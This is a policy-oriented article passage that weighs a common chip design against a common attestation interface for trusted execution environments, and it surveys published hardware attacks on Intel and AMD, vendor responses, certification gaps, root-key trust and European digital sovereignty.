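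Researchers could also prove a single design correct once, instead of repeating the work for each vendor. The talk *Specification and Formal Analysis of Attestation Mechanisms in Confidential Computing* presents a general model of attestation that applies to any TEE, but the researchers still had to analyze Arm CCA, Intel TDX and SCONE separately. However, proofs about attestation usually assume that the chip's signing key stays secret, and several of the attacks below break that assumption.

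With one evidence format and one set of rules for reading it, developers would write one verifier. That would have prevented mistakes such as WhatsApp's misreading of AMD's patch levels.

The last argument is that customers could leave a flawed supplier more easily. *Digital dependency*, from heise online, quotes Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), who says uniform security requirements and interoperability make it possible to change providers. She was talking about cloud companies, but the same applies to chips. But this argument supports only a common interface, because if every maker used the same design, a customer who left one over a design flaw would find the same flaw at the next.

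### The case for several designs

If all chips shared a design, one flaw could expose every enclave at once. A shared interface may instead offer only the features that all platforms support. For example, SEV-SNP has no run-time measurement registers, so such an interface would keep TDX customers from using theirs.

Chipmakers would also have less freedom to improve their designs. AMD needed three versions of SEV to stop hypervisors from remapping a VM's memory, and its newest chips also hide the encrypted data from the hypervisor. Hiding that data matters for AI because researchers have used visible ciphertext to recover neural networks' weights and users' inputs. Under a common design, AMD might have had to persuade its competitors before making either change. Such agreement can be slow, as with RISC-V's open specification, which was still unratified in mid-2026.

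### Which designs did the attacks break?

Most of the physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. BadRAM instead uses a memory module whose configuration chip the attacker has altered.

| Attack | Access needed | Designs affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Control of the host's software and brief access to a memory module | AMD SEV-SNP severely, Intel's designs only slightly | AMD added a startup check |
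| WireTap (2025) | Interposer | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Intel considers it out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer costing under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Intel considers it out of scope; no fix for the memory encryption |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Intel and AMD plan no fix |
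| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the hypervisor and startup firmware, but no physical access | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD acknowledged the flaw and said a fix was possible |

BadRAM and Fabricked support the case for several designs. heise online's *BadRAM* reports that the BadRAM attack mainly affected AMD's server chips. On Intel's chips, it revealed at most which memory locations a program used, and Intel's newer designs already checked for this kind of tampering at startup.

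*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes how malicious startup firmware could interfere with the connections inside an AMD chip while SEV-SNP was being set up. An attacker could then read and change a confidential VM's memory. The attacker could also make an altered VM report the measurement of an approved one, which worked every time in the researchers' tests. Intel and AMD both promise protection against malicious startup firmware, but Intel checks the firmware's settings with signed code that runs on the main processor, while AMD relies on its security processor.

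*TDXdown* affected only Intel's TDX, and anyone who controlled the host could carry out the attack without physical access. Intel addressed part of the attack in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found a flaw that affects AMD's SEV-SNP when the processor feature for running two tasks at once on one core is turned on.

AMD's longer list of recent flaws doesn't show that its chips are less safe. Schlüter and colleagues chose to test AMD partly because it publishes documentation and some source code. They could not test Intel's equivalent checks, because Intel keeps them proprietary and undocumented, or Arm CCA, because no hardware was available. According to Arm's documents, its chips will accept only signed startup code. AMD is the only vendor known to be affected by Fabricked, but nobody has shown that the others are immune to similar attacks.

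A common design would not necessarily be easier to review. Reviewers need documentation and source code, which makers could publish without adopting the same design. If makers agreed on a design and kept it secret, there would be only one to review, but few people could review it.

### How shared memory encryption spread the damage

Battering RAM and TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD because the two companies made similar compromises in memory encryption. As Keysight (2025) explains, server memory carries hundreds of gigabytes per second, and encryption has to keep up. Vendors therefore chose a deterministic method, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory bus can see when a value repeats and gradually work out what it is.

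The second compromise was to leave out freshness, the original SGX's guarantee that memory returns the latest value written to it. Battering RAM says Intel and AMD gave it up to protect larger memories, and that defending against the attack it describes would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption, according to The Hacker News (2025).

In September 2026, researchers showed that the problem also affects current servers. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an interposer costing less than $200 that makes the processor accept outdated data as current. The attack works against TDX, SEV-SNP and the newer version of SGX, but the attacker must also control the server's software. On TDX, the researchers read a VM's private memory and changed a launch measurement so that their own VM could pass as a trusted one. They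 demonstrated the memory read only in TDX's default integrity mode, so customers who use the optional mode may be better protected.

The damage can also spread to other companies' products. Attackers could use attestation keys stolen from CPUs through TEE.fail to pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running AI workloads without any TEE protection. A company that had carefully checked its GPUs could still have been deceived.

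Having two vendors therefore didn't produce two independent kinds of memory protection. Intel and AMD chose the same weaknesses without a common standard, because cloud customers wanted large memories and little loss of speed. A standard could have required freshness from everyone, so that no company gained an advantage by leaving it out. But the same companies would probably have written that standard, and large AI models need the same large memories that led Intel and AMD to give up freshness.

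### When does a second vendor help?

Suppose a chatbot runs on both AMD and Intel servers, and its app accepts valid evidence from either. An attacker who steals a signing key from one AMD chip may be able to impersonate the service to every user. Adding a second vendor makes this service easier to attack, because the attacker can choose the weaker platform.

A second vendor helps if the app can stop accepting AMD evidence while the Intel servers keep running. The company would need enough spare capacity and a tested Intel version, which a common interface would make cheaper to maintain. It would also need to know about the flaw. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, but the public learned of it only in April 2026. They point out that cloud providers have to learn about a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the fix, even though in confidential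 computing the provider may be the attacker.

The strongest arrangement is to require both vendors' protections at once, so that an attacker has to defeat both. Apple comes close to this on Google Cloud, where it requires two independent roots of trust. However, the second protection adds little if the same weakness affects both.

### What the vendors leave out

Intel and AMD do not regard most of these physical attacks as failures of their products. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigation against an attack that requires access to the motherboard. The Confidential Computing Consortium, by contrast, counts listening on the memory bus as a basic attack that a TEE should resist, so by its standard TEE.fail does show that the products failed.

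Knowing that an attack is physical is not enough for a customer to predict whether the vendor will fix it. AMD fixed BadRAM, which requires altering a memory module, but declined to fix the attack through the motherboard. Startup firmware is untrusted on both SEV-SNP and TDX, so Fabricked was in scope for AMD even though the physical attacks were not.

Other platforms have different trust boundaries. For example, Nitro Enclaves relies on Amazon's hypervisor, and CoVE makes memory encryption optional. Customers may not even be able to tell from a product's name whether they can check its protection. The DSK, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, notes that developers usually have to build a feature into each application before its users can see the attestation.

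Vulnerability catalogs give customers only part of the information they need. Cyberus Technology advises customers to check them regularly, but a comparison by Sardar and colleagues found no entries for WireTap or TEE.fail. Fabricked has a severity score of 5.9 out of 10, or "medium", although it gives an attacker full access to a VM's memory. The score reflects how hard an attack is as well as how much harm it does, so a medium score should not reassure a customer who trusts no one at the cloud provider.

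### Does certification make the promises comparable?

No certification scheme made different trusted execution environments comparable as of October 2025, when ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the field in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*. The obvious candidate is Common Criteria, an international system in which laboratories test products against published security requirements. The set of requirements for one type of product is called a protection profile.

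ANSSI had certified several TEEs under Common Criteria, but none that offered secure remote execution, which includes attestation to a distant customer. No protection profile covered that use, and nobody had evaluated SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP or Arm CCA for it under Common Criteria.

ANSSI suggests that customers start from the attacker they fear. It distinguishes four:

| Attacker | ANSSI's assessment |
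|---|---|
| Another customer on the same server | Ordinary virtual machines should be adequate, and confidential VMs add a useful layer |
| A malicious administrator | Confidential computing helps, but only with full attestation and software hardened against the host |
| Someone with physical access | Outside the vendors' promises |
| The manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain | Outside the vendors' promises |

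Even against the second attacker, ANSSI considers the technology insufficient if the administrator carries out targeted, active attacks. It recommends a trusted provider or dedicated hardware instead. It also concludes that confidential computing cannot by itself meet one set of requirements in SecNumCloud, France's security framework for cloud providers.

German health regulators place more trust in TEEs. Eisoldt and colleagues write that the certification body gematik requires them for uses such as electronic patient records, where providers must be technically unable to profile users or reach the cryptographic keys. Requiring a TEE by name doesn't guarantee that result, because the same researchers found gaps in every cloud product they examined.

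A protection profile for remote execution would be more useful to buyers than a common chip design. It could list the attackers a product must withstand and let each maker choose how. Laboratories would still have to keep up with firmware updates, because a certificate for one version shows little about the next.

### Who holds the keys?

A standard cannot remove the need to trust the manufacturer. Every attestation check ends at a key that the verifier accepts without further proof. AMD keeps the private key at the top of its certificate chain, and Intel runs the certificate authority at the top of its own. If either company issued a false certificate, or a government forced it to, a verifier would accept the resulting evidence even if it were in a standard format.

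Keys can also leak from individual chips. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) describes how someone with physical access could run their own code on AMD's security processor and extract secret keys, with consequences for "the entire SEV ecosystem". An attacker can use one stolen key to make an unprotected machine anywhere appear protected.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a more serious problem on AMD's Milan server chips, where a software-only attack can extract the root seed of the attestation keys. An attacker with that seed could calculate the new key that comes with each firmware update, so a compromised machine could appear fully updated.

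A TPM from another manufacturer can add a second signature, but it also adds another company to trust. More openness would help customers judge whether that trust is justified. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) argues that open-source firmware, technical documentation and outside audits reduce the need for blind trust, but that companies may hesitate to pay for them because the returns are unclear. A standard could require these measures.

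#### Digital sovereignty

The manufacturer's keys also matter for governments' digital sovereignty, meaning control over their own systems without dependence on foreign suppliers. Carina Hilt, a spokesperson for the BSI, told The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty". She added that it does not remove dependence on other services, such as identity and key management.

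The BSI is also concerned about hardware. It told the German parliament in a written statement that Europe depends on suppliers outside the EU for almost all strategically important IT components, including processors, and called for technical analysis that is independent of manufacturers. In April 2026, the BSI presented its C3A criteria for cloud autonomy. Silicon Saxony (2026) links them to the threat of "cyber dominance", in which manufacturers keep permanent access to their customers' systems and data. The criteria are meant to show how sovereign a cloud service is, which is separate from how well its TEE resists an attack.

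A common interface would help a German agency move from AMD to Intel, but both are American companies. To reduce its dependence on them, the agency would need a supplier it trusts more. Even with a European chip built to an open specification, the manufacturer would hold a root key.

### A common interface is the better goal

| Argument | Common interface | Common design |
|---|---|---|
| One target for review and proof | Applies to shared software and protocols | Applies to the hardware too, if makers publish it |
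| Fewer verifiers | Applies if the fields also have common meanings | Applies |
| Easier exit from a flawed supplier | Applies | Fails when the flaw is in the design |
| One flaw hits everyone | Applies to shared software, which developers can update | Applies to chips, which may need replacing |
| Only the weakest platform's features | A real risk, but optional features reduce it | Depends on how demanding the design is |
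| Less room to improve | A small risk | A large risk |

A common interface can still spread a flaw. The relay weakness in attested TLS affected services on both AMD and Intel because they used the same kind of protocol. Developers could move to another protocol without replacing any servers. But a server whose memory encryption lacks freshness may keep that weakness until its owner retires the server.

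The interface should therefore report differences in protection instead of hiding them. A client could require freshness, for example, and refuse a platform that lacks it, much as Prévost and colleagues propose for other features. Manufacturers would then have a reason to compete on protection as well as speed. The report would still depend on the manufacturer's honesty, so independent laboratories would have to test whether each chip has the features its manufacturer claims.
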